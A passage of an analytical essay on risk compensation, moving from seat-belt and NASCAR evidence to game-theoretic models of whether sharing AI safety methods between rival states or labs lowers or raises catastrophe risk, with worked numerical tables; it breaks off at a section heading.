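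In the abstract of his 1975 article, quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman concludes that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that the rules had not reduced road deaths. Trends over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents, though his cross-sectional data did not show this pattern. Only part of the offset he described is risk compensation, because he also counted the safety that people would have demanded without any rules.

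Later studies mostly found smaller offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some change in behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used records of seat-belt use from every US jurisdiction. It found that belts saved fewer lives than the federal road-safety agency had estimated, but it found no significant evidence that belted drivers take more risks.

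*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. Studies based on crash tests and crash records put the reduction at 25 to 69 percent, while later studies of state seat-belt laws put it at 4 to 9 percent. Maheshri and Winston argue that the higher figures are too high, partly because they leave out how drivers respond to belts. But the gap does not measure risk compensation, because a law persuades only some drivers to buckle up and so saves a smaller share of lives than a belt does among people who wear one. People who choose to wear belts may also be more careful drivers.

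How much more risk drivers take seems to depend on the safety device. Maheshri and Winston cite their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. But they report that newer driver-assistance systems have reduced accidents by 11 to 14 percent.

An experiment in the Netherlands did find compensation. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* reports that people who habitually refused to wear seat belts drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when an experimenter asked them to buckle up. These people may respond more strongly than most drivers, and the experiment did not measure injuries.

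### Racing drivers

In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, because racing removes much of the variation in roads, weather and drivers found in ordinary accident data. They analysed races and accidents from 1972 to 1993, a period of major safety improvements. According to Building Speed, they found that making the cars 10 percent safer increased reckless driving by about 2 percent. They also followed five drivers with long careers, who had more accidents as their cars became safer.

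The result was more accidents but fewer injuries. If a safer car reduces injuries per accident by 10 percent and accidents rise by 2 percent, total injuries still fall by about 8 percent.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a sudden rule change that required racing drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint called the HANS device. Using data from individual races, they found that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews, who did not have the new protection. A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 NASCAR races between 1994 and 2013. It found that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8 percent for each 10 percent improvement in driver safety, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014).

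The response may have been much stronger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which would mean that riskier driving fully offset the safety gains.

Racing is therefore good evidence that risk compensation happens, but none of these studies shows that it increases the danger to the drivers themselves. In Trammell's model without a performance limit, and with v at 0 or above, C rises at least in proportion to S. In the NASCAR estimates, recklessness rises much less than proportionally, although recklessness and C are not measured in the same units. Racing drivers also have rivals, so some of their response may come from competition.

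### From drivers to states

None of these studies concerns governments, so they apply to military AI only if states meet the same conditions. Drivers feel the effect of better brakes every day, but a state has little experience of the rare accidents that matter most, such as AI agents starting a war by mistake, and has to rely on tests and exercises. It could easily overrate or underrate a new safety method.

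A state would need years to build a new weapon in response to safer technology, but a commander could almost immediately let existing battle-management agents act without human approval. A state might also use safer agents in more places, where their mistakes would harm civilians or neighbouring countries. The studies by Peltzman and by Pope and Tollison describe similar risks to pedestrians and pit crews.

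How much a state holds back depends on v, its satisfaction with life without the technology. Trammell suggests that v might be higher in the United States than in China because the United States is richer, but says the reverse is possible. Without a performance limit, increasing S from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 100 to 78 percent at v = 3 and from 61 to 47 percent at v = 1, while at v = 0 it stays at 37 percent. A state with higher v is therefore safer at both levels of S, but its survival falls by more percentage points when S rises.

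The performance limit depends on what the state wants the technology for. If it uses battle-management agents only to save its officers time, it has little reason to make them plan faster than its units can carry out orders. But if an opponent also has such agents, planning faster than the opponent becomes valuable in itself, so the state has more to gain by accepting risk.

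## Whether cheaper safety lowers total risk when two sides compete

A developer with no rival can wait for a technology to become safer, but a state in a race may lose by waiting. Stafford and colleagues modeled this problem and found that making a technology safer lowers the disaster risk if both states already deploy the strongest version they can, but may raise it if they have been holding back.

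### Three levels of knowledge

In the model, two states compete to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, both choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 1 can deploy only a weaker version of the technology, while a state at level 2 can deploy either the weaker version or a stronger one. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win with no risk of disaster. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance, α, of moving up a level, so a state that waits may be able to win more safely later.

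For battle-management agents, the weaker version might propose plans for officers to approve, while the stronger one sends orders directly to units. Sometimes the two versions differ only in procedure. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order. This made a fast response more certain but also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

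The risk of a deployment depends on how well the state understands what it deploys. A state that deploys the strongest version it can causes a disaster with probability δ₀ (delta zero), the full-deployment risk. If it deploys one level below its limit, the probability falls to δ₁, the partial-deployment risk. The weaker version therefore carries a risk of δ₀ for a state at level 1, which has just learned to build it, but only δ₁ for a state at level 2.

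A deployment may also achieve nothing, for example because the other side has a good defence, and then the race continues. If the two states deploy different versions, the stronger one takes effect first, and the weaker one matters only if the stronger one achieves nothing. If they deploy the same version, the order is random.

The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −η, where η is enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Adding 1 to these payoffs gives the same values as in the earlier race models. If neither state ever wins or causes a disaster, each gets between 0 and −η.

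In the paper's main numerical example, α is 25 percent and δ₁ is 5 percent. The weaker version achieves nothing half the time, and the stronger version 5 percent of the time. Stafford and colleagues then vary δ₀. When δ₀ is 19 percent, a deployment that takes effect has these chances:

| Deployment | Disaster | Win | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger version, state at level 2 | 19% | 76% | 5% |
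| Weaker version, state at level 2 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Weaker version, state at level 1 | 19% | 31% | 50% |

### When a safer technology raises the risk

The race starts with the leader at level 2, the laggard at level 1, and enmity at 0.3. The paper charts the disaster risk. The percentages here come from solving the model with the same values.

| Full-deployment risk (δ₀) | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Disaster risk |
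|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 19% | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | Deploy the stronger version | 9.6% |
| 16% | Deploys the stronger version | Deploys the weaker version | Deploy the stronger version | 17.1% |
| 10% | Deploys the stronger version | Deploys the weaker version | Deploy the stronger version | 10.7% |
| Just over 5% | Deploys the stronger version | Deploys the weaker version | Deploy the stronger version | 5.4% |

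At 22 percent, both states wait. The laggard has a 43 percent chance of catching up before the leader reaches level 3. If it does, both states deploy the weaker version, which they now understand fairly well, and the risk of a disaster from that point is 8.7 percent. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of 3.7 percent.

Now suppose a new test method cuts δ₀ to 19 percent for both states. If they kept making the same choices, nothing would change, because neither was deploying at its limit. But the method changes what each would do in a tie. When both tied states deploy the weaker version, each expects a payoff of −0.224. A state that switches to the stronger version on its own almost always settles the race at once, so its main worry is causing a disaster itself, and its expected payoff is about −(δ₀ + 0.014). Switching therefore pays if δ₀ is below about 0.21. (Stafford and colleagues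 put this threshold at about 20 percent.)

At 19 percent, both tied states switch, and each expects −0.32, which is worse than if both had kept to the weaker version. The risk of disaster from a tie is now 20 percent. The leader anticipates this, so it now deploys the weaker version immediately rather than give the laggard time to catch up. The overall risk of disaster more than doubles, even though the technology is safer. Early deployments by the leader account for 7.0 percentage points of that risk, and ties account for the other 2.6.

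The laggard still waits when δ₀ is 19 percent, but once δ₀ falls below about 17 percent, it prefers to deploy the only version it has. The leader then switches to the stronger version, partly to win before the laggard can cause a disaster. The disaster risk jumps again, to 17.1 percent when δ₀ is 16 percent.

Below 17 percent, neither state has a riskier version to switch to. Each deploys at its limit at every stage of the race, so further safety improvements lower the disaster risk almost one for one. Cutting δ₀ from 10 percent to just over 5 percent, the lowest value possible in this example, lowers the disaster risk from 10.7 to 5.4 percent. Trammell's single developer behaves similarly once it reaches its performance limit.

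A large enough improvement can outweigh the states' riskier choices, but it may have to be very large. If δ₀ starts at 19 percent, it would have to fall below about 9 percent to lower the disaster risk. If it starts at 22 percent, even a cut to just over 5 percent would raise the disaster risk.

The paper's first proposition covers the case where both states start at level 2. If the partial-deployment risk is low enough and the weaker version is neither very likely nor very unlikely to have an effect, the disaster risk rises with δ₀ up to a threshold, where it drops and then stays constant. Stafford and colleagues prove this for a tie, but rely on computations over a wide range of values for a race with a leader and a laggard.

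### What each side expects of the other

These results are a best case, because Stafford and colleagues report the equilibrium with the lowest disaster risk when the model has more than one. At 22 percent, there is also an equilibrium in which each state deploys the stronger version in a tie because it expects the other to do so. The leader then deploys the weaker version from the start, and the disaster risk is 10.0 percent instead of 3.7 percent.

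If the states are in that worse equilibrium, cutting δ₀ to 19 percent lowers the disaster risk slightly, to 9.6 percent, provided they keep making the same choices. The harm from sharing a small improvement therefore depends on what the states expected of each other beforehand. Sharing can do more harm if each trusted the other to hold back in a close race, because a safer technology can destroy that restraint.

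### Why safety gains help bitter enemies more reliably

Raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 makes losing twice as bad, so the laggard accepts much more risk to avoid it. It deploys whenever δ₀ is below about 31 percent, up from 17 percent. Tied states deploy the stronger version when δ₀ is at most about 34 percent.

| Full-deployment risk (δ₀) | Disaster risk at enmity 0.3 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.6 |
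|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 22% | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| 32% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 36% | 3.7% | 8.1% |

Between bitter enemies, the cut from 22 to 19 percent reduces the disaster risk from 23.5 to 20.3 percent, although it more than doubled the risk at the lower enmity. Bitter enemies are already deploying at their limits, so a safer technology gives them no new reason to take risks. A cut from 36 to 32 percent would still raise the disaster risk, because at those levels even bitter enemies hold back somewhat.

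Less hostile states show more restraint, so a safety advance can erode more of it. Stafford and colleagues conclude that the advance must therefore be larger to reduce the overall risk when enmity is low. Even so, higher enmity never lowers the disaster risk in their model. At a δ₀ of 22 percent, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the disaster risk from 23.5 to 3.7 percent, which is a larger reduction than the states could achieve by cutting δ₀ to just over 5 percent while enmity stayed high.

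Diplomacy could therefore change the effect of shared safety methods. A method that lowers risk while two states are hostile might raise it a few years later, after relations have improved and both states have begun to hold back their most dangerous systems.

### Making the weaker version safer

A lower δ₀ makes the technology safer, but it does not lower the cost of safety (c) in the strict sense used for the earlier race. A state at level 2 that chooses the weaker version over the stronger one reduces its chance of getting any result from 95 to 50 percent. If δ₀ is 22 percent and δ₁ is 5 percent, the state gains 17 percentage points of safety, so it gives up about 2.6 points of performance for each point of safety. If a new method lowers δ₀ to 19 percent, the state gains only 14 points of safety and gives up about 3.2 points of performance for each.

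Lowering δ₁ has the opposite effect. Suppose δ₀ is 19 percent and enmity is 0.3, and researchers cut the risk of the weaker version from 5 to 2 percent for a state at level 2. Tied states then prefer the weaker version, and the disaster risk falls from 9.6 to 3.2 percent. This supports a suggestion by Stafford and colleagues that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead of a more dangerous one.

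But states can respond to this kind of help by taking more risk too. A safer alternative lowers the disaster risk when it replaces something more dangerous, but it can raise the risk when states would otherwise have waited. For example, if δ₀ is 22 percent and δ₁ is 8 percent, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology, and the disaster risk is 0. Cutting δ₁ to 5 percent leads both states to deploy the weaker version in a tie, which raises the disaster risk to 3.7 percent.

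A better test of battle-management agents that need human approval could lead one state to choose them over agents that act alone, but it could also lead a more cautious state to field battle-management agents for the first time.

### Help for only one side

Stafford and colleagues always change δ₀ for both states at once, so their published result is about help that both states receive. The effect of helping only one state has to be inferred, for example by solving the same race with a different δ₀ for each state. In this table, δ₀ starts at 22 percent for both states, and the help lowers it to 19 percent for whoever receives it.

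| Who receives the help | Disaster risk at enmity 0.3 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| Laggard only | 9.8% | 23.4% |
| Leader only | 9.8% | 20.5% |
| Both sides | 9.6% | 20.3% |

When enmity is 0.3, it doesn't matter which side gets the help. In a tie, the state with the safer technology deploys the stronger version, and the other state does better by deploying the stronger version too than by letting its rival go first. One-sided help therefore ends restraint on both sides, even though only one state's technology has become safer.

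When enmity is 0.6, helping the leader works almost as well as helping both, while helping the laggard does almost nothing. The leader's stronger version takes effect first and settles the race 95 percent of the time, so the laggard's safety rarely matters. In a real conflict, both states might field their agents at once, and the laggard's safety would then matter more. Stafford and colleagues expect their qualitative results to hold even if the side with the weaker deployment could also cause a disaster in the same period, but they do not study one-sided help.

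These results differ from the earlier worked example with unequal safety costs, where helping the leader lowered the risk and helping the laggard raised it. In that example, both sides had already given up much of their safety to compete. Here, two moderately hostile states start by waiting, and helping either one can end the wait.

Jensen and colleagues study one-sided help, but as a discount on computing power. They warn against judging moderate help by the effects of very large help. The same warning applies to safety methods, because small improvements to δ₀ can raise the risk even when a large one would lower it.

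### A second model with a milder result

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation's web app is based on. In the model, an AI company chooses a point on its curve trading safety against performance, much as an investor chooses between safer investments and riskier ones with higher expected returns. When a safety breakthrough shifts the curve upwards, companies move along it towards higher performance and more risk. Competition can make them move far enough to cancel the whole safety benefit.

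Companies can respond to a safety breakthrough by taking more risk only until they reach the performance limit. Companies that care little about safety may already be there, in which case any breakthrough makes them safer. More careful companies are further from the limit, so they have room to take more risk. For them, a small improvement may not make the outcome safer, and only the largest improvements are guaranteed to. An exception is a breakthrough that also helps researchers build more powerful systems, because it moves the limit and lets companies already there take more risk. Modeling Cooperation expects these companies to add less risk than companies far from the limit.

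So far, this agrees with Stafford and colleagues. But Modeling Cooperation considers an outright rise in total risk an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the chance of winning follows a particular formula, and Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions quite restrictive.

Stafford and colleagues, who include three of the model's five authors, warn in their abstract that safety gains will be "attenuated or reversed" by extra risk-taking when states are not deploying the riskiest technologies. The results probably differ partly because the two models offer different numbers of options. Stafford and colleagues give a state at level 2 only two versions to deploy, so a tiny improvement can move it from a 5 percent risk to a 19 percent risk. With many versions in between, the same improvement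 might move it only slightly.

The jumps in the tables are therefore poor forecasts of how large real jumps would be. But some military choices do come in large steps. A government either requires an officer to approve each strike or lets the agents strike without approval, and there may be few useful options in between. A small improvement in test results could change that decision, as in the model with two versions.

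Other assumptions seem to matter less. Stafford and colleagues get the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when even the highest knowledge level carries some risk, and when more than two states compete. They leave out the cost of research and keep the rate of learning fixed, so they cannot show whether a shared safety method would also help a state learn faster.

Both are 2022 working papers, and neither appears to have been published in a journal since. Stafford and colleagues mark their November 2022 draft as preliminary.

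### Sharing early or waiting

The case for sharing a safety method early is strongest if rivals already deploy the most powerful systems they can. They then have little room to respond by taking more risk, so any improvement makes the race safer. Under the US strategy of January 2026, moving too slowly is considered a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which suggests that at least one major military is close to deploying the most powerful systems it can.

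A state that waits to perfect a useful method before sharing it may also share it too late to help. In the numerical example, when both states deploy at their limits, the race has a 97.5 percent chance of ending in the first period, so a state that waited would almost certainly be too late.

Other models suggest that safety work can reduce the danger while competition continues. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing labs normally use 5 percent of their computing power for safety. A rule requiring 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though each lab still gains as much from going faster. A joint limit on speed lowers it to about 4 percent. The rule forces labs to do more safety work, whereas a shared method only makes that work easier. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, making safety work easier was still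 enough to make both sides safer.

The case for waiting is strongest if a rival is holding back from deployment because it fears a disaster. Stafford and colleagues point out that major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they worry about civilian deaths and accidental escalation. A partial improvement in safety might convince governments that such weapons are safe enough while the remaining risk is still large. The same could happen with nuclear command, where a more reliable warning system might lead a state to automate decisions it now leaves to people.

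In such cases, Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to withhold results until researchers can greatly reduce the risk of the powerful system. Their advice is for scientists and engineers, but they say policymakers should also consider the problem before sharing safety methods with other governments. Waiting keeps a state's options open, because it can still share a method later but cannot take it back once its rival has learned it.

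Each argument can be right about a different system in the same country. A military may already use AI to sort intelligence reports as fast as it can but still require an officer to approve every strike. Better tests for the intelligence system would probably make it safer without changing much about how the military uses it. A test that makes autonomous strikes look somewhat safer could remove the main reason for requiring approval, so before sharing it, the sender would need much stronger evidence that the remaining risk was small.

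## Whether cheaper safety brings deployment forward

A method that makes a deployment safer may also make it happen sooner. Suppose a state would put battle-management agents into service at the start of year 7, with a 10 percent chance that the switch to them causes a disaster. A rival then shares a test method, and the state makes the switch at the start of year 4 instead, with an 8 percent chance. The risk over the decade falls from 10 to 8 percent, but the risk in year 4 rises from 0 to 8 percent.

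If the danger lasts as long as the agents are in service, even the risk over the decade can rise:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Start of service | Year 7 | Year 4 |
| Chance of disaster per year in service | 4% | 3% |
| Chance of disaster in year 4 | 0% | 3% |
| Chance of disaster by the end of year 6 | 0% | 8.7% |
| Chance of disaster by the end of year 10 | 15.1% | 19.2% |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable system, from state hazard, the danger of keeping a system in use. Deploying earlier lengthens exposure to state hazard, so state hazard has to fall further before the help reduces total risk.

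### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) calculates timing and risk separately. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety lowers the "conditional doom risk", the probability of a catastrophe once someone has built AGI, but delays AGI's arrival.

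The three researchers find that giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on conditional doom risk changes sign at a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI below that size and to lose above it, but they race in both cases. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to the same summary, extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each can spend on both speed and safety.

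The result closest to cheaper safety is that extra resources make AGI arrive sooner. Suppose a firm spends 70 units on speed and 30 on safety, and a new method makes safety work a fifth cheaper. The firm can now get the same safety for 24 units. If it treats the 6 units it saves like any other extra resources, AGI arrives sooner. But safety now also costs less relative to speed, so the firm might instead move resources from speed to safety and reach AGI later. The result about resources therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that cheaper safety leads to earlier deployment.

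It also concerns resources for every firm, so it does not show what happens when only one receives help. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. By the same logic, the side that receives help might slow its rival by visibly using the help for safety, or speed its rival up by using it to go faster.

### Deploying before the rival does

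In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states watch the value of AGI grow and decide when to deploy it. Deployment costs I, and a safe system is worth V to the side that deploys first and nothing to the other. A disaster costs each side D. If s is the safety level (the paper writes it as π), the two sides can expect

deploying first: sV − (1 − s)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − s)D

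The expected cost of a disaster, (1 − s)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A side therefore prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/s, however large D is. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for values of V between I/s and (I + (1 − s)D)/s, which are high enough to make a side go first but too low to give it a positive expected payoff.

A higher s lowers the trigger, I/s, so both sides deploy at a lower value of V. It also narrows the suicide region, whose width is (1 − s)D/s. Both statements follow from the paper's formulas, but the paper does not calculate deployment dates and leaves the best time to deploy for future work.

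We can calculate a deployment date by adding the paper's formula for safety research, s = 1 − exp(−λt), where t is the number of years before deployment and λ (lambda) is how fast researchers learn to make the system safe. In the table, I is 10, V starts at 12 and doubles every four years, and a shared method doubles λ for both sides.

| | Deployment | Safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
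| λ = 0.1 | 4.7 years | 0.37 | 63% |
| λ = 0.2, if the sides kept the old date | 4.7 years | 0.61 | 39% |
| λ = 0.2, when the sides race | 3.2 years | 0.48 | 52% |

The sides deploy almost a year and a half sooner and lose slightly more than half of the safety gain, but the system they deploy is still safer than before. It is safer for any steadily growing V, because each side deploys when s = I/V, and an earlier date means a lower V and therefore a higher s.

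Help for one side changes the comparison because the disaster terms no longer cancel. A side that believes its own system is safer has an extra reason to go first, which the paper calls the saviour premium. Its trigger becomes

V = (I − D × (own safety − rival's safety)) / own safety

The next table keeps I at 10, sets D at 20, and holds the safety levels fixed over time. Both sides agree on what those levels are.

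| Safety of A | Safety of B | A's trigger | B's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If A alone becomes safer, its trigger drops from 20 to 5. If A then shares its method with B, A's trigger rises to 12.5 because A no longer needs to protect the world from B's system. The paper concludes that actors who worry most about a rival's poor safety have the strongest incentive to race. On this reading, sharing a method with the less safe side would delay the first deployment.

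Sharing the method could also bring the first deployment forward. At V = 5, A expects to lose 10 whether it or B deploys. If A knows that B will not deploy until V reaches 32, A can wait and deploy later on much better terms. Once the method is shared, B becomes a threat at V = 12.5, which gives A a reason to deploy earlier. Whether A should expect sharing to delay deployment therefore depends on how well it can predict B.

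### Labs that choose how fast to go

In the preemption model, a single deployment determines the whole outcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead models three labs choosing how much computing power to put into capability research during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. More research shortens the period, and a lab that reaches the end earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

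The central quantity is the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. (Cumulative hazard adds up the danger over time, so a hazard of 0.12 means a catastrophe probability of about 11 percent.) In a race between N identical labs, each settles on the research share at which

value of a month = N × r + m × (N − 1) × w

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, m is decisiveness per month of head start, and w is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard its speed creates. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, m = 0.075 and w = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least that much. If the labs chose one common speed to maximise their joint payoff, a cut of 0.25 percent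 would be enough.

Cheaper safety means a higher safety yield, the knowledge gained from a month of safety research. A higher yield leaves the right-hand side unchanged but affects the value of a month in two opposite ways. Each month removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but less danger is left to remove. The paper reports the research shares and risks below. The months for the 1.25 and 1.5 rows come from its formula for arrival dates.

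| Safety yield, relative to the main scenario | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk at the old 50% share | Catastrophe risk when labs race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 14.6 months | 86% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 16.9 months | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 15.6 months | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 14.6 months | 32% | 44% |

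Better safety research first slows the race and then speeds it up. At the lowest yield, labs learn so little from a month of delay that they go as fast as they can, so an improvement gives them a reason to slow down. Once the yield is above its level in the main scenario, further improvements make arrival earlier, and the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

Total risk falls with every improvement in the table, but the risk by a given date may not. In the main scenario, the labs are only about halfway through the capability range after 15 months. Three quarters of the hazard remains, so the chance of a catastrophe by then is about 29 percent. With twice the yield, the labs finish the range by month 15 and have already run the full 44 percent risk. A government worried about the next 15 months would therefore prefer the old method, even though the new one is safer over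 the whole takeoff period.

In the published results, every lab has the same yield. If only one lab's yield rises by 25 percent, the equations imply that that lab speeds up about as much as it would if all three were helped, arriving after roughly 17 months. Its rivals barely react, because with the prize in the main scenario, a small change in one lab's speed has almost no effect on the others' incentives. Total risk falls from 75 to about 72 percent. With a larger prize, the rivals would speed up too.

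### When restraint survives

Contrary to the preemption paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a high enough risk can stop a race. The conclusions differ because in the preemption model, the rival deploys even if one side holds back, so waiting prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable system, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer until its rival catches up.

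In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once either goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α (alpha) and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β (beta). Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

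In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, h. Suppose both firms start at the threshold. Each can pace, rising with the threshold at speed g, or race at speed 1. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but racing exposes them to the hazard h. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last.

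A higher hazard makes both firms prefer pacing together, but that may not be enough to stop them from racing. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α without getting the rival to slow down too, so it slows only if h is above (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never slows earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

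Safety can improve in two ways here, and they work in opposite directions. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress (a higher g) favours pacing and that a lower hazard favours racing. This table applies their cutoffs to a race with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 per year:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What the firms may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
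| 12% | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | Pace |
| 7% | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | Pace or race |
| 4% | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | Race |
| 4% | 0.7 | 3% | 6% | Pace or race |
| 4% | 0.85 | 1.5% | 3% | Pace |

When the hazard is 12 percent, both firms stay at the threshold and run no risk. Cutting it to 4 percent leads them to race, with a 33 percent chance of a disaster within ten years. A better emergency shutdown system might have this effect, because it makes an overly capable system less dangerous without making it safe.

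A method that speeds up safety research can bring deployment forward for firms that already pace but delay it for firms that were racing. If a capability takes seven years to reach at full speed, firms that pace reach it without risk after 14 years at g = 0.5 and after 10 years at g = 0.7. Firms that race reach it after seven years, but if the higher g leads them to pace, they deploy it after 10 years instead.

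Racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that can hide new systems until they deploy them. Secrecy makes pacing more fragile because it gives a cheating firm time to build a lead. At hazards between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if systems can't stay hidden for too long. With g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 12 percent a year, their formula puts the limit at 6.5 years for a hazard of 7 percent, but only 1.5 years for 5.5 percent. If firms can hide new systems for two years, even a fall in the hazard from 7 to 5.5 percent would end the pacing.

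Both firms share one safety threshold in this model, so its results do not cover help for one side. A natural extension gives each firm its own threshold, beyond which its system is dangerous. Suppose help lets firm B's threshold rise at speed 1, so B can race safely. B will then race whatever firm A does, and A holds back only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. In the example with g = 0.5 and a hazard of 7 percent, A could have paced alongside B before the help, but afterward A races past its own threshold. Both firms therefore deploy earlier, and A's deployments are unsafe.

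### When an earlier deployment is no worse

Someone who favours sharing can reply that an early deployment does no harm if it is safe enough. If the danger comes all at once, suppose help lowers the risk of the deployment from p₀ to p₁ and brings it forward by T years. The expected loss from a disaster falls if

p₁ < p₀ × exp(−rT)

where r is now a yearly discount rate, which makes an early disaster count for more than a late one. In the opening example, p₀ is 10 percent and T is 3 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, p₁ has to be below 8.6 percent, so the 8 percent deployment passes. Any benefit from having a working system sooner makes the condition easier to meet.

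If the danger continues while the system is in use, the extra years of use add risk too. To lower the total risk over the decade in the opening table, the help would have to cut the yearly risk from 4 percent to below 2.3 percent. Over fifty years, cutting it to below about 3.7 percent would be enough, because three extra years add little to more than forty years of use.

In the preemption race, doubling the learning rate cuts the disaster risk from 63 to 52 percent and brings deployment forward by 1.4 years. This change passes the test for a one-off danger, because it lowers the expected loss at any discount rate up to about 13 percent. The change does not pass when it leads firms to stop pacing because the hazard has fallen from 12 to 4 percent. Those firms previously ran no risk, so p₀ is 0 and any dangerous deployment raises the expected loss.

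Labs can speed up in response to better safety without being reckless. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that follow a common rule also speed up when the safety yield rises by 25 percent. Their takeoff period shortens from 69 to about 58 months, while the risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares the racing states with a planner who counts both sides' losses and deploys only once V exceeds (I + 2(1 − s)D)/s. With D at 20 and the growing V used earlier, the planner would deploy after 8.2 years at the slower learning rate, with a 44 percent risk of disaster, and after 5.8 years at the faster rate, with a 31 percent risk. The racing states deploy after 4.7 and 3.2 years, respectively. Better safety research justifies earlier deployment, but the racing states still deploy more than two years too early.

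## Why a trailing side gambles, and whether safety help restrains it

A side that expects to lose a race has less to protect than one that expects to win, so it may deploy a system that it would consider too dangerous if the race were level. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Safety help might give such a side a less dangerous way to compete, or it might make the gamble more attractive.

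### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

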